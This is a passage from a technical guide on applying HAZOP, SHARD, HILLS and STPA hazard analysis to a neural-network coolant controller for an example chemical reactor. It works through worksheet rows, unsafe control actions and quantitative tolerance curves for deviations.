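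The problems SHARD finds can justify its cost. In a trial at British Aerospace Airbus, it revealed a problem that the project team had not found until rig testing. The analysis cost less than one twenty-fifth as much as the redevelopment that followed, although Pumfrey warns that this one discovery distorts the comparison.

Pumfrey's advice on saving effort partly applies to neural networks. Pumfrey advises analysts to begin with the outputs and work back to the inputs, because a computer can cause harm only through its outputs. In conventional software, this lets them pass quickly over any internal flow that feeds only a harmless output. In a neural network, every input usually feeds every output, so this eliminates few inputs. It still helps to know which output errors are dangerous before looking for their causes. Pumfrey also found that a full team was worthwhile only for high-level analysis,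 and that two people worked better than one on the details. For a neural network controller, a full team might analyze the outputs, while a process engineer and someone who trained the network analyze the rest.

Combinations of deviations are harder to analyze than single ones. The 33 single deviations form 528 pairs, and Broomfield warns of a combinatorial explosion when analysts combine process deviations with the states of the computer's inputs and outputs. The IEC standard suggests following a HAZOP with a fault tree, a diagram that works back from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it. Because a network's outputs change together, a team should at least examine the pairs that push the plant towards the same hazardous state, such as more feed with less cooling.

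Guide words also miss some single causes. Broomfield cites a study of sulphur dioxide and ammonia storage in which HAZOP identified 77 contributors to accidents and two other techniques found another 23.

The last place to apply guide words is the training process and the inside of the network. A conventional study will not reach either because, according to the IEC standard, HAZOP covers only what appears on the drawings. A piping and instrumentation diagram has no symbol for a reward function, for example. If the team draws a separate diagram of the training steps, it can find causes early enough to remove them. However, the chain from a fault in the training data to the position of a valve is long and uncertain.

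### HILLS and the inside of the network

Qi and colleagues developed HILLS (Hierarchical HAZOP-Like method for Learning-Enabled Systems), which they describe as the first HAZOP-like attempt to cover the internal behaviour of machine learning components. The method divides a system into three levels, with a separate study for each.

The system level is close to an ordinary HAZOP, with hardware, users and data transmission as nodes. At the machine learning lifecycle level, the nodes are development steps, such as collecting data, labelling them, choosing training settings and deploying the model. At the lowest level, the network itself, each layer is a node if the network has up to five layers. In larger networks, analysts group layers into blocks by function. Qi and colleagues call a problem at either of the two lower levels a "latent hazard", because it can cause harm only through the system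 above it.

Some of the old guide words receive new meanings at the lifecycle level. "Less" and "more" refer to the amount of data, and "part of" to an incomplete structure, definition or setting. There are also five new words:

- "wrong", for an incorrect setting or value
- "invalid", for data that may conflict with another component
- "incomplete", for data values with something missing
- "perturbed", for data that an attacker has altered
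- "incapable", for data that nobody can label

Their example is an underwater vehicle that finds its dock with a camera and an object-detection network. At the system level, the deviation "no action" on the link from the camera could send the vehicle on an erratic path. The suggested remedies include an acoustic guidance system and keeping a safe distance when the position is uncertain. At the lifecycle level, "wrong label" leads to low prediction accuracy, and one remedy is to check the labels. Inside the network, "wrong extracting" of image features leads to wrong outputs, and the causes include unsuitable training settings.

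The worksheets become less useful at the lower levels. The camera row lists a physical event, a consequence for the vehicle and a piece of equipment that would help. One of the rows for the network lists "imprecise extracting" as the deviation, "wrong outputs" as the result, too few layers as the cause and more layers as the remedy. An engineer could write that about almost any network. The row also doesn't identify the situations in which the outputs would be wrong, which someone deciding whether to trust the vehicle needs to know. Qi and colleagues allow a team to stop before the lowest level if remedies at higher levels deal with all the hazards, which seems sensible for a process plant too.

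Qi and colleagues connect the levels in two ways. The first is to look for shared guide words. For example, a team that finds "no localisation" in the lifecycle study would consider a link with "no action" in the system study. This works only when the analysts choose the same word for related problems, and Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the choice is quite subjective. The second is a Bayesian network, a diagram that assigns probabilities to causes and their effects. The probabilities in their example are illustrative, and they leave open how a team would obtain real ones.

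The example's most important limit for controllers is that the published analysis covers only perception, even though the vehicle project also used deep reinforcement learning to plan the vehicle's motion.

The lifecycle level is still worth adapting. A policy trained by reinforcement learning has no labels, so its nodes would be the simulator, the reward, the range of simulated disturbances, the training run and the transfer to the plant. Applying the guide word "part of" to the example reactor's simulator quickly reveals that the coolant delay is missing. A policy trained without that delay may rely on coolant that responds instantly, so its cooling would arrive late on a real plant.

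In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) adapted SHARD's five guide words to a two-armed robot that supports patients during breast X-rays. "Commission", for example, became a movement without a valid trigger. They combined SHARD with an analysis of unsafe control actions and found that many hazards arose without any component failing, from premature actions, mismatched timing and people misreading the robot's state. Process plants have similar problems when operators and automatic controllers share a task. However, the robot's layered stops would be a poor model for the example reactor, where holding the last output is itself dangerous.

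### Six rows for the example reactor

The worksheet below applies the guide words to the network's one output, the coolant temperature. As in an ordinary HAZOP, the consequences assume that the safeguards (the trip at 370 K and the fallback controller) don't act. The "reverse" and "late" rows assume that the network responds as strongly as the fallback controller, changing the coolant temperature by 2 K for each 1 K change in reactor temperature.

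| Deviation | Plant state | Cause | Consequence | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No response: coolant stays at 300 K | 351 K, 0.5 mol/L | Temperature transmitter sticks at 350 K | Reactor reaches 370 K in a little over 40 seconds | Give the fallback controller its own transmitter and compare the two |
| Less cooling: coolant at 310 K instead of 300 K | 350 K, 0.5 mol/L | Failed transmitter sends 300 K, the bottom of its range | Reactor reaches 370 K in about 20 seconds | Treat a reading at either end of the range as an instrument failure |
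| More cooling: coolant at 290 K instead of 300 K | 350 K, 0.5 mol/L | Reward penalises high temperature but not unreacted A | Reactor falls to about 332 K in 30 seconds; A reaches 0.8 mol/L in about 90 | Add a low-temperature limit and a penalty for unreacted A |
| Reverse: coolant warms as the reactor heats up | 351 K, 0.5 mol/L | Training data contain few states above 350 K | Reactor reaches 370 K in under 25 seconds | Check the sign of the response throughout the envelope |
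| Late: coolant responds after 10 seconds | Near 350 K, just after a disturbance | Training simulator has no coolant delay | Temperature swings grow | Measure the real delay and add it to the simulator |
| Other than: coolant follows the concentration and warms to 304 K | 352 K, 0.52 mol/L, after the feed becomes richer | In the training data, A was high only when the reactor was cold | Reactor heats at 23 K per minute at first | Test states in which temperature and concentration are both high |

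The "no response" row shows a weakness in the specification. The fallback controller takes over when an instrument fails, but a transmitter stuck at 350 K appears to be working, so nothing would trigger the switch to the fallback. Even if an operator switched by hand, the fallback would also hold the coolant at 300 K if it read the same transmitter.

In the "more cooling" row, the danger comes later, because unreacted A accumulates while the reactor cools. The high-temperature trip does not act during this time, and an operator may take the falling temperature as a sign that the reactor is becoming safer. Suppose the network then warms the coolant to 310 K to bring the reactor back. With the coolant at 310 K, the equations have only one steady state, at about 384 K, so the reactor heats past 350 K and through the trip setting with a large amount of A still to react.

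The "late" row depends on how fast the reactor responds. For the linear equations, a proportional gain of 2 stops working once the delay exceeds about 9 seconds, and sampling every 5 seconds already adds an average delay of 2.5 seconds. On a slow distillation column, a delay of 10 seconds would hardly matter.

An "other than" deviation is probably the hardest to find by watching normal operation. While the feed is constant, a hotter reactor contains less A, so a policy that responds to concentration looks much like one that responds to temperature. The two policies respond in opposite ways only when something unusual, such as a richer feed, raises both temperature and concentration. At 352 K and 0.52 mol/L, the reactor needs coolant below 293 K, but this policy supplies it at 304 K.

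"Part of" and "as well as" have no meaning for a controller with a single output. Pumfrey recommends writing "not applicable" instead of leaving the row out, so that later readers know someone considered the guide word. They will need the entry if the network later controls the feed rate as well.

A complete worksheet should include a row for "oscillating". A network that alternates between 290 and 310 K at every sample, whatever the reactor's temperature, supplies coolant at 300 K on average. Because the reactor is unstable at 350 K, this output controls it no better than a frozen one.

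### Common faults in the worksheet

The easiest mistake is to enter "model error" as the cause. It fits every row, and the only action it suggests is to improve the model. Under Pumfrey's rule for finding causes, analysts instead consider faults in the signal or the component that sends it, faults in whatever feeds that component, and cases where the component works properly but receives the wrong instruction.

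For "less cooling", the team would ask whether the network gives a poor output for correct readings, a reasonable output for a false reading, or the output that its reward favoured. The remedies are, respectively, different training data, a better instrument and a new reward. If the plant has recorded the network's inputs, an engineer can often tell a false reading from a poor response by comparing the inputs with a second instrument's readings and rerunning the network on them offline.

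Rows without a plant state are just as common, perhaps because a conventional worksheet has no column for it. "Coolant too warm at 310 K" is incomplete because its effect depends on the state of the reactor. With the reactor at 350 K and 0.5 mol/L, it leads to a trip in about 20 seconds. At 340 K and the same concentration, the reactor's temperature barely moves at first, and warm coolant is a reasonable way to bring it back to 350 K. Without the state, one engineer may reasonably call the row critical and another may reasonably delete it. In the simulated polymerisation start-ups that Chan and colleagues studied, a row for "coolant at 400 K" would similarly need to include the hour of the start-up.

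A detailed study also needs the hazardous states identified at the plant level. The team that tried SHARD on the aircraft subsystem had no such results, and their discussions of individual signals spread to maintenance procedures and the training of ground crews.

Another mistake is to record deviations that nobody can measure, such as "erratic control" or "poor decision". Pumfrey originally divided wrong values into detectable and undetectable ones, but the aircraft team could not agree on what this meant. Some members asked whether any device could detect the error, while others asked whether the proposed design did. The solution was to answer the first question and then record what detection the design included.

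In the example reactor, the holding temperature makes "less cooling" detectable only if the plant measures the concentration of A. If it has no analyser, the team should record the deviation as undetectable until the temperature responds. The plant then needs either a new instrument or a safeguard fast enough to act on temperature alone.

The worksheet should also identify the version of the network. In the braking study, the analysts suggested changes and then continued as if the designers had already made them, so their analysis ended up matching no version of the design. Retraining can change a policy's response in every state at once, so a worksheet without a version number may describe a controller that no longer exists.

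## Check the result with an analysis of unsafe control actions

A guide-word worksheet for the network covers one signal from one controller. Accidents can also happen when every controller does its job but the combination is dangerous, or when an operator gives a reasonable command at the wrong moment. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method designed for such cases, and a team can use it to check a guide-word study. Nancy Leveson, who originated STPA, treats safety as a control problem in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026). In her view, an accident happens when the people and machines controlling a plant do not keep it within its safety constraints.

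### Four steps, starting from the hazards

STPA starts with the harm, whereas a HAZOP team starts with a deviation and works out whether it could do harm. The STPA analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths or a burst vessel, and then the hazards, which are plant states that could lead to a loss. For the example reactor, the list of hazardous states already includes too high a temperature and too much unreacted A.

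Next, they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls the plant and what information each controller gets back. In the example, the network and the fallback controller can each set the coolant temperature, the operator switches between them, and the trip acts at 370 K. HAZOP usually uses a piping and instrumentation diagram instead. *A Systems Approach to Safety using STAMP/STPA* (Thomas, 2020) points out that this kind of diagram emphasises physical flows. An operator's decision to switch the network back on is not a physical flow, so the diagram can leave it out.

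The third step is to find the unsafe control actions. *Appendix C — Unsafe Communication*, which follows Leveson's work, defines these as control actions that lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. An action can be unsafe in four ways.

| Category | Example for the coolant temperature | Nearest guide words |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | No extra cooling when the reactor is at 351 K and 0.5 mol/L | No |
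| Given | Coolant at 310 K when the reactor is at 350 K and 0.5 mol/L | More, less, reverse, as well as, other than |
| Wrong timing or order | Cooling 10 seconds late after a disturbance near 350 K | Early, late, before, after |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Full cooling ends while the reactor is still at 351 K | None |

In the last step, the analysts work out what could cause each unsafe action. One possible cause is an error in the controller's representation of the plant, which Leveson calls its process model. The process model can be wrong because feedback is missing, false or late, and a controller with a correct one can still take an unsafe action. In conventional software, the process model may be a set of variables that an engineer can read. A trained network has no such variables, so analysts have to work out which different plant states would produce the same inputs.

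Every entry includes the plant state because an action is seldom unsafe in itself. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines on landing. Unfolding the legs produced false signals of a landing, and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface, though the same command would have been correct on the ground. Guide-word worksheets often leave out the plant state, but an STPA entry is by definition incomplete without it.

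### Two entries for the example reactor

A full entry identifies the controller, the action, the plant state and the hazard. For example, an entry for the network could be "The network returns the coolant from 290 K to 300 K while the reactor is still at 351 K, and the reactor overheats."

Suppose a disturbance takes the reactor to 353 K at 0.5 mol/L, and the network correctly requests the coldest coolant it can, 290 K. After 10 seconds, the reactor is at about 351 K and cooling quickly. If the coolant then returns to 300 K and stays there, the reactor temperature rises again and reaches the trip temperature about 50 seconds later. If the network instead keeps requesting 290 K for the full 15 seconds, the reactor reaches about 349 K. After the same return to 300 K, it then cools toward its cold steady state, where unreacted A builds up.

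The dividing line between too little and too much full cooling is about 12 seconds. Because the network can act only every 5 seconds, it must choose between 10 seconds, which is too short, and 15 seconds, which is too long, unless it keeps adjusting the coolant afterwards.

This fault is easy to miss when checking single outputs. At 351 K, after the 10 seconds of cooling, coolant at 300 K is only about 1 K warmer than the temperature that would hold the reactor steady, so a reviewer might well accept it. Possible causes include a transmitter that reads one degree low and a reward function that penalizes cold coolant. To check for the fault, an engineer would start simulations at 353 K and examine several consecutive outputs.

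The other entry is about the operator: "The operator switches the network on while the reactor is at 340 K and 0.7 mol/L, and the reactor overheats." The reactor might be in this state after too much cooling. A network trained only on normal operation may respond as if the reactor were slightly cold and output a coolant setpoint of 310 K. The reactor returns to 350 K in about 20 seconds, but with 0.65 mol/L of A instead of 0.5. It then keeps heating even if the coolant drops immediately to 290 K, and it reaches the trip about a minute after the operator switches the network on.

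An operator could easily make this mistake because the low temperature looks safe and, without an analyser, nothing in the control room shows the extra A. The example controller's specification is also incomplete, since it lets the operator switch the network off at any time but sets no conditions for switching it on again. An interlock could prevent the operator from switching it on unless both temperature and concentration are close to normal.

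Leaving the fallback controller in charge would not help, because it also warms the coolant when the reactor is cold, and from this state it too reaches the trip in under a minute. The plant therefore needs a separate recovery procedure. A worksheet limited to the network's output would not have shown this need.

### What the categories add, and where they are coarser

The clearest addition is duration, which has no guide word in the table for continuous policies. STPA also covers every controller in the diagram. The example reactor has five control actions: two coolant settings, switching the network on, switching it off, and the trip. Four categories for each action make 20 questions before the analysts consider different plant states, compared with 33 combinations of guide words and signals for the network alone.

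The categories fit a command such as "close the valve" better than an output that varies continuously. The example network always requests some coolant temperature, so strictly speaking it never fails to give one. At 352 K and 0.52 mol/L, the reactor needs coolant below 293 K. If the network requests 296 K, two analysts may agree that the request is dangerous but put it in different categories. One may record that the network gave too little cooling, and the other that it did not give cooling, because the reactor is still heating up.

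The categories also don't capture the size of a control action. Coolant at 296 K and coolant at 310 K can both be classed as "given", although the first heats the reactor at about 6 K per minute and the second at about 36 K per minute. Analysts can write the number into the entry, but the category does not prompt them to. Oscillation is also hard to classify, because each swing would count as a separate action that stopped too soon.

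Analysts have used STPA on continuous controls. In a 2018 flight-test study, Castilho, Urbina and de Andrade examined a light aircraft's crosswind take-offs and found that badly timed rudder reversals could lead to loss of control. This is still a timing problem, which STPA's categories handle well. For a neural network, it seems sensible to keep "more", "less", "reverse", "oscillating" and "too fast" as prompts within the "given" category.

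### The fertilizer-plant comparison

The best evidence comparing the two methods in a process plant comes from a study of a fertilizer plant's carbon dioxide removal unit. Jamal, Arif, Arooj and Thomas presented it at an American Institute of Chemical Engineers symposium in 2022, and the abstract published by MIT describes it as a blind study. Leveson gives a longer account of the study.

A qualified HAZOP team studied the unit before it went into operation and produced 436 actions, most of them about interlocks, alarms, control actions, procedures and conditions such as "no flow". Reviewers independently checked the results for gaps. The plant later had a hydrogen fire. One contributor was a requirement that the HAZOP had missed, to cut off the seal gas supply valve when the methanator tripped. (A methanator is a reactor that turns leftover carbon oxides into methane.)

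A separate team then applied STPA to the same unit, using only information available before the unit began operating and without knowing about the fire. The team anticipated the causes of the incident and the corrective actions the plant had since taken. It was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, had less than half the time, and knew the system less well, although its members could ask specific questions during the analysis. According to the researchers, the HAZOP team had not adequately considered unsafe logic in the automatic controllers, conflicting commands from several controllers, or operators' mistaken assumptions about the automation. Both teams found physical problems such as a blocked valve.

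This result is impressive, but it comes from a single plant. The researchers compared the methods on a unit where the HAZOP was already known to have missed something important, so HAZOP could not have done better than STPA on that incident. A fair test would also include plants where an STPA had missed something. Thomas also co-wrote the STPA handbook, and Leveson has an obvious interest in the method's success.

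The unit had no learned controller either. The missed requirement concerned a valve that should act on a trip, a discrete command of the kind that the four categories suit best. The study therefore gives good reason to use STPA to examine the switching logic around a network, but little evidence about how well STPA finds faults in the network's continuous output.

Leveson's claims about STPA have become more careful. The 2018 handbook claims that in all the comparisons made, STPA found every causal scenario that older methods found, plus others, at much lower cost. In 2026, Leveson writes that very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP exist and that the published ones have methodological weaknesses, including inexperienced STPA teams, and calls for comparisons of cost.

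### Why plants keep HAZOP

HAZOP has practical advantages even if another method gives a better result on one plant. According to the consultancy Primatech, it is the most common method of process hazard analysis in the world, and regulators commonly accept it. Plant engineers know how to run a HAZOP, and existing studies give them a baseline when something changes. It also covers physical deviations well. Pipes can still block and pumps can still fail when a neural network controls the plant, so a plant that dropped its HAZOP would lose much more than it gained.

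Regulators may come to accept STPA more widely. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ran seminars and workshops in which its staff used STPA to find flaws in control system designs that teams using traditional methods had missed. The participants considered it a suitable complement to existing reviews, not a replacement. Thomas was also an author of that investigation. The United Nations aviation agency, ICAO (2024), has published guidance on the method.

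Leveson's response to the case for HAZOP is that the causes of accidents have changed. Software rarely breaks down, and it does harm while doing exactly what its developers intended, usually because they misunderstood the plant or left out a situation the plant could enter. An analysis that looks for broken parts and departures from intent can miss this because the software is working as intended.

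The 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, is a good example. Operators were restarting a unit after maintenance and warming its reactors with ethylbenzene. Everyone believed it could not react with the catalyst, but the catalyst's composition had changed over the years and nobody had retested it. As the pressure rose, an automatic system closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, which also trapped the gas. The reactor burst even though the protective devices had worked as designed.

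The automatic control system was set up for normal operation. It gave the operators little or no help during start-up, when they most needed it, and did not stop the process when temperature and pressure reached unsafe levels. The operators could not see how fast the temperature was rising and thought the reactor was starting too slowly, so they added heat. A network trained mainly on steady operation could leave operators in the same position.

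Leveson's argument applies only partly to neural networks, because their developers seldom specify an intended output for each state. If anything, the lack of such specifications strengthens the case for starting the analysis from hazards.

### STPA on learning-enabled systems

So far, few published STPA studies cover learned systems, and most of those are outside process plants. Bowers and Thomas (2023) applied STPA to an aircraft controlled by a neural network, according to MIT's list. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies the method to the most capable general-purpose AI systems and recommends starting early in development, although analysts can also study systems already in use.

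*RL-STPA* is the closest match to a process controller, and it includes experiments, which the four steps of STPA lack. An analyst can use STPA to determine that ending full cooling at 351 K would be dangerous, but must run the network to find out whether it does that.

### Which method to use

STPA is the better choice before the plant has detailed drawings, because it needs only the control structure. Moving the network above conventional controllers or giving the operator another measurement is also cheapest at this stage.

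STPA, used alongside the plant's existing HAZOP, also suits a network that only advises operators. The pipes and valves have not changed, and the network can cause harm only by influencing what the operator believes and does.

If a network adjusts set points within narrow limits, and there are stable controllers below it and an independent trip, it is probably enough to add the network to the existing HAZOP as one more cause.

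The team should use both HAZOP and STPA for direct control, start-up, or any plant where people and controllers often hand over control to each other. *Using the STAMP Systems-Based Approach to Identify Hazards* (2022) recommends STPA for start-up, maintenance and abnormal situations, working from a control structure drawn for that mode rather than from the procedures or piping drawings. The HAZOP can remain the formal study for the regulator, and two or three people can do a smaller STPA of the network, its fallback and the operator.

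The team should then match the two sets of results. Each unsafe control action should have a worksheet row with the same plant state, and each dangerous row should have a matching unsafe control action. In the example, the "more cooling" row matches cooling applied too long, but no row matches the operator's switch at 340 K, so the team has to add one.

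## Turn each guide word into a measured deviation and find how much the plant tolerates

A worksheet row such as "less cooling at 350 K" applies whether the coolant is one kelvin too warm or ten. Either error would eventually make the example reactor overheat, but the smaller one leaves several times as long to correct it. To decide whether a trained network is acceptable, engineers need to measure how far its output deviates and find how much deviation the plant can tolerate.

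### Choose a reference

To measure a deviation, engineers need a value for the intended output. They can take it from a trusted conventional controller, an optimiser, or a calculation of which outputs keep the plant safe.

A conventional controller is the easiest reference to compare the network against because most plants already have one, often as the fallback. An engineer gives both the same measurements and subtracts one output from the other. But a conventional controller can also be wrong. In *Use of LOPA and HAZOP Concepts for Complex Automated Hazard Identification*, Danko, Janošovský and colleagues (2019) simulated a propylene glycol reactor with an ordinary proportional-integral controller on its cooling water. When one feed fell by 17 percent, the controller caused lasting temperature oscillations. The output of a network that handled this case well would differ a lot from the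 controller's.

A difference from a good controller can also be harmless. Suppose a network always sets the coolant temperature 5 K higher than the example reactor's fallback would, but still lowers it by 2 K for each degree the reactor heats up. The reactor settles about 3 K too hot and stays there. If the coolant is instead stuck at 305 K, the reactor overheats within a minute. At 350 K and 0.5 mol/L, both faults give the same output, 5 K above the fallback's, so the deviation in a single state cannot distinguish them.

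An optimiser gives a more demanding reference. *PC-Gym* compares learned policies with a model predictive controller that has a perfect model of the plant and knows every future disturbance. In a simulated five-stage extraction column, the best policy followed the set point almost as closely as the optimiser did, partly by varying the gas flow, which the optimiser held constant. Subtracting one gas flow from the other would give a large but harmless deviation. Unless a network was trained to imitate the optimiser, its deviation from the optimiser mostly measures differences in control style and lost performance.

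The remaining option is to accept every output that keeps the plant safe. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) describes the standard calculation, which starts from a set of failure states and finds the other states from which the plant will reach them under worst-case disturbances, whatever the controller does. An output is a dangerous deviation only if it takes the plant into one of these unrecoverable states. This test ignores harmless differences, but it needs a good plant model, and it takes far more computation as the number of plant variables grows. It also gives little warning, because almost any output is acceptable for a few seconds when the plant is far from the unrecoverable states.

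It seems best to judge the network's deviations against the safe outputs and to use the conventional controller to find states worth examining. A large difference between the network's output and the conventional controller's is a reason to run a simulation to see whether the difference matters.

### Write the guide words as formulas

In the table below, *u*(*t*) is the network's output, *r*(*t*) the reference output, *e* = *u* − *r* their difference, *h* the sampling interval, *u*₀ the normal output and ε a difference small enough to ignore.

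| Guide word | What to measure | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| More, less | Size | Largest and smallest value of *e*(*t*) |
| No | Time frozen | Longest time *u* stays constant while *r* moves by more than ε |
| Early, late | Delay | The shift τ that minimises Σ (*u*(*t* + τ) − *r*(*t*))²; positive means late |
| Reverse | Sign | Share of samples with (*u* − *u*₀)(*r* − *u*₀) < 0 |
| Too fast | Rate | Largest value of \|*u*(*t* + *h*) − *u*(*t*)\| / *h* |
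| Oscillating | Wasted movement | Σ \|*u*(*t* + *h*) − *u*(*t*)\| − \|*u*(end) − *u*(start)\| |
| Any of these | Duration | Longest unbroken time with \|*e*\| > ε |

The measures detect different faults. If a network switches the coolant set point between 290 and 310 K every 5 seconds, its average error against a reference of 300 K is zero, but the set point moves a total of 240 K per minute.

"Other than" needs a different test, because the fault is that the output follows the wrong measurement. An engineer can change one input at a time and record how far the output moves. A policy that follows concentration instead of temperature barely responds when only the temperature input changes. For "part of" and "as well as", the engineer applies the formulas to each output separately and looks for one that moves without the output it should move with.

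### State what the plant must do

The formulas describe the controller's signal, but the hazards are states of the plant. Signal temporal logic, a notation for requirements on signals over time, lets engineers write the list of hazardous states in a form a computer can check. In *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), a requirement consists of inequalities joined by "and", "or", "not" and "until". The operators "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇) are derived from these, and each has a time interval.

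If 0.8 mol/L is the limit on unreacted A, a requirement for ten minutes of operation is

□[0,10] (*T* < 370 and *c* < 0.8)

A run either meets this requirement or fails it. Its robustness value also gives the margin. For an inequality, the value is the distance from the limit. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "always" takes the smallest over the interval, and "eventually" takes the largest. Kelvin and moles per litre are not comparable, so each distance should first be divided by its value in normal operation:

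ρ = smallest value over the run of min( (370 − *T*)/20, (0.8 − *c*)/0.3 )

The robustness is 1 if the reactor stays at its normal state and 0 if it just touches a limit. A run that peaks at 358 K and 0.53 mol/L has distances of 0.6 and 0.9, so its robustness is 0.6. A run that reaches 372 K has a robustness of −0.1 or lower.

The notation can also set deadlines. For example, □[0,10] (if *T* > 355, then ◇[0,1] *T* < 352) requires the reactor to cool below 352 K within a minute whenever it exceeds 355 K. A reactor that stayed at 356 K for five minutes would meet the first requirement comfortably and fail this one. Zhang and colleagues point out that a reward function cannot directly express some requirements of this kind, which is one reason to check a policy separately from the reward that trained it.

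For "early" and "late", a margin in time is more useful than a margin in temperature. *Combined Left and Right Temporal Robustness for Control under STL Specifications* (2023) measures how far a signal can shift earlier or later without changing whether it meets a requirement. In *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) train policies to have such a margin. To test a delayed controller, engineers should add the delay to the simulation and rerun it rather than shift a recorded signal, because late cooling leaves the reactor hotter, which changes every later output.

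### From endless signals to two numbers

A coolant signal can have infinitely many shapes, but the requirement involves only a few plant quantities. Two signals with different shapes are equally dangerous once they have brought the reactor to the same state. Engineers can therefore sort signals by their effect on the hazardous states.

For the example reactor, one number captures almost all of that effect. With an added term for coolant that is δ*T*c away from 300 K, the reactor's linear equations are

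dδ*c*/d*t* = −2 · δ*c* − 0.0357 · δ*T*

dδ*T*/d*t* = 209.2 · δ*c* + 4.38 · δ*T* + 2.09 · δ*T*c

Multiplying the first equation by 43.3 and adding it to the second gives an equation in a single combination of temperature and concentration, *z* = δ*T* + 43.3 · δ*c*:

d*z*/d*t* = 2.83 · *z* + 2.09 · δ*T*c

The weight 43.3, which is 209.2/(2 + 2.83), is the value that makes the right-hand side depend on *z* alone. The other independent combination decays on its own, so whether the reactor escapes depends on *z*. One extra degree is therefore as bad as an extra 0.023 mol/L of A.

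The fallback controller can lower the coolant from 300 K to 290 K, so its authority is 10 K. With full cooling, *z* falls only if 2.83 · *z* < 20.9, or *z* < 7.4 K. Above that, the reaction produces heat faster than the coldest coolant can remove it.

Now suppose the reactor is at its normal state and the coolant becomes *d* kelvin too warm and stays there. Then

*z*(*t*) = 0.74 · *d* · (exp(2.83 · *t*) − 1)

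Setting this equal to 7.4 K gives the longest time the error can last before the fallback must take over:

*t* = ln(1 + 10/*d*) / 2.83 minutes

The reactor's tolerance curve allows about 51 seconds for an error of 1 K, 23 seconds for 5 K and 15 seconds for 10 K.

The curve also covers errors that vary over time. For any error signal, *z* is a sum of past errors with positive weights, and older errors weigh more because they have had longer to grow. Among all signals that never exceed *d*, the constant error *d* therefore raises *z* fastest. In the linear model, if the network's error stays below 5 K and lasts less than 23 seconds, the fallback can always recover the reactor from overheating, however the error varied during that time.

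The guarantee can be pessimistic. A coolant temperature that switches between 10 K too warm and 10 K too cold every 5 seconds, starting warm, takes about 44 seconds to push *z* past 7.4 K, but the curve gives a limit of only 15 seconds. An engineer who needs the extra time can put the actual signal into the equation for *z*.

Because the tolerated time depends on the logarithm of the error, reducing a constant error from 1 K to 0.1 K extends it only from 51 to 98 seconds. In an unstable plant, a small uncorrected error is almost as serious as a large one, and the network's response to a rising temperature matters more than its accuracy at 350 K.

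The same equation gives the set of safe outputs for each state. With one decision every 5 seconds, any coolant temperature from 290 to 310 K is safe for the next interval if *z* is below about 4.3 K. When *z* is 6 K, the coolant must be below about 299 K, and when *z* is 7 K, it must be below about 292.5 K.

The closest precedent for such a curve comes from computer security. In *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2017) calculated how long an attacker could command a controller before a trusted safety controller could no longer save the plant. The plant must stay within its limits until the computer has restarted, the safety controller must then keep it there, and the plant must end in a state from which recovery is certain. The longest permissible time was 1.23 seconds for a laboratory helicopter and 6,235 seconds, or about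 an hour and three quarters, for the temperature of a simulated warehouse. The example reactor's permissible time is much closer to the helicopter's.

How long the reactor tolerates a deviation depends strongly on its starting state. A frozen coolant temperature does no harm while *z* is exactly zero, but the further the reactor has already drifted, the less time remains. *SCOPE* (2020) finds the same dependence on starting state for industrial controllers that stop sending commands, which corresponds to the guide word "no".

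### Where the curve is too optimistic

The linear equations hold only near 350 K. Solving the full reactor equations numerically gives shorter time limits, because the reaction rate rises more steeply as the temperature increases. A recovery counts as successful here if the reactor stays below 370 K.

| Coolant too warm by | Linear formula | Full equations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 K | 51 seconds | about 40 seconds |
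| 5 K | 23 seconds | about 17 seconds |
| 10 K | 15 seconds | about 11 seconds |

In all three runs, the fallback loses control of the reactor once *z* reaches about 5.2 K, not 7.4 K. The formula's error can be larger from other starting points. With the coolant temperature frozen at 300 K and the reactor at 351 K, the formula gives 42 seconds, while the full equations allow a little under 30. By 42 seconds, the reactor has nearly reached the trip. The formula helps explain how tolerance depends on size, but engineers should take the numbers they rely on from the full model.

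These times include everything that must happen before the coolant changes. At 10 K, the 11 seconds are about two sampling intervals, so a monitor that waits for two bad samples before switching would use nearly all of that time.

The model also leaves out coolant lag and instrument noise. If the coolant temperature approached its set point with a time constant of 10 seconds, recovery would become impossible once a sudden disturbance raised *z* above just 5.0 K, even in the linear model. Noise makes *z* uncertain, and calculating *z* at all requires an analyser for A.

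Recovery also depends on the fallback. At 340 K and 0.7 mol/L, the state in which the operator switched the network on, *z* is only −1.3 K. A controller that acted on *z* could easily hold the reactor, but the proportional fallback reads only temperature and loses control of it. The tolerance curve assumes that the fallback applies full cooling whenever the reactor needs it, but this fallback does so only when the reactor is at least five degrees too hot.

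A simulation can give a good robustness value even when the fallback has lost control of the reactor. With coolant 10 K too warm, the fallback loses control when the reactor is at only about 356 K, and a simulation that ended there would give a robustness of 0.7. Engineers should either continue each run until the outcome is clear or add the limit on *z* to the requirement.

### Assume the network can output anything

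The coarsest analysis ignores what the network has learned. Engineers assume the network can send any signal within its output limits, in any order, then calculate every state the plant could reach. If none of these states is hazardous, the network needs no further safety analysis for the hazards considered.

Kafash, Giraldo and colleagues (2017) developed this argument in *Constraining Attacker Capabilities Through Actuator Saturation* for attackers who take over a plant's commands. They enclose the reachable states of a linear system in an ellipsoid and check whether it touches the dangerous region. The argument doesn't depend on the attacker's aims, so it applies equally to a badly trained network.

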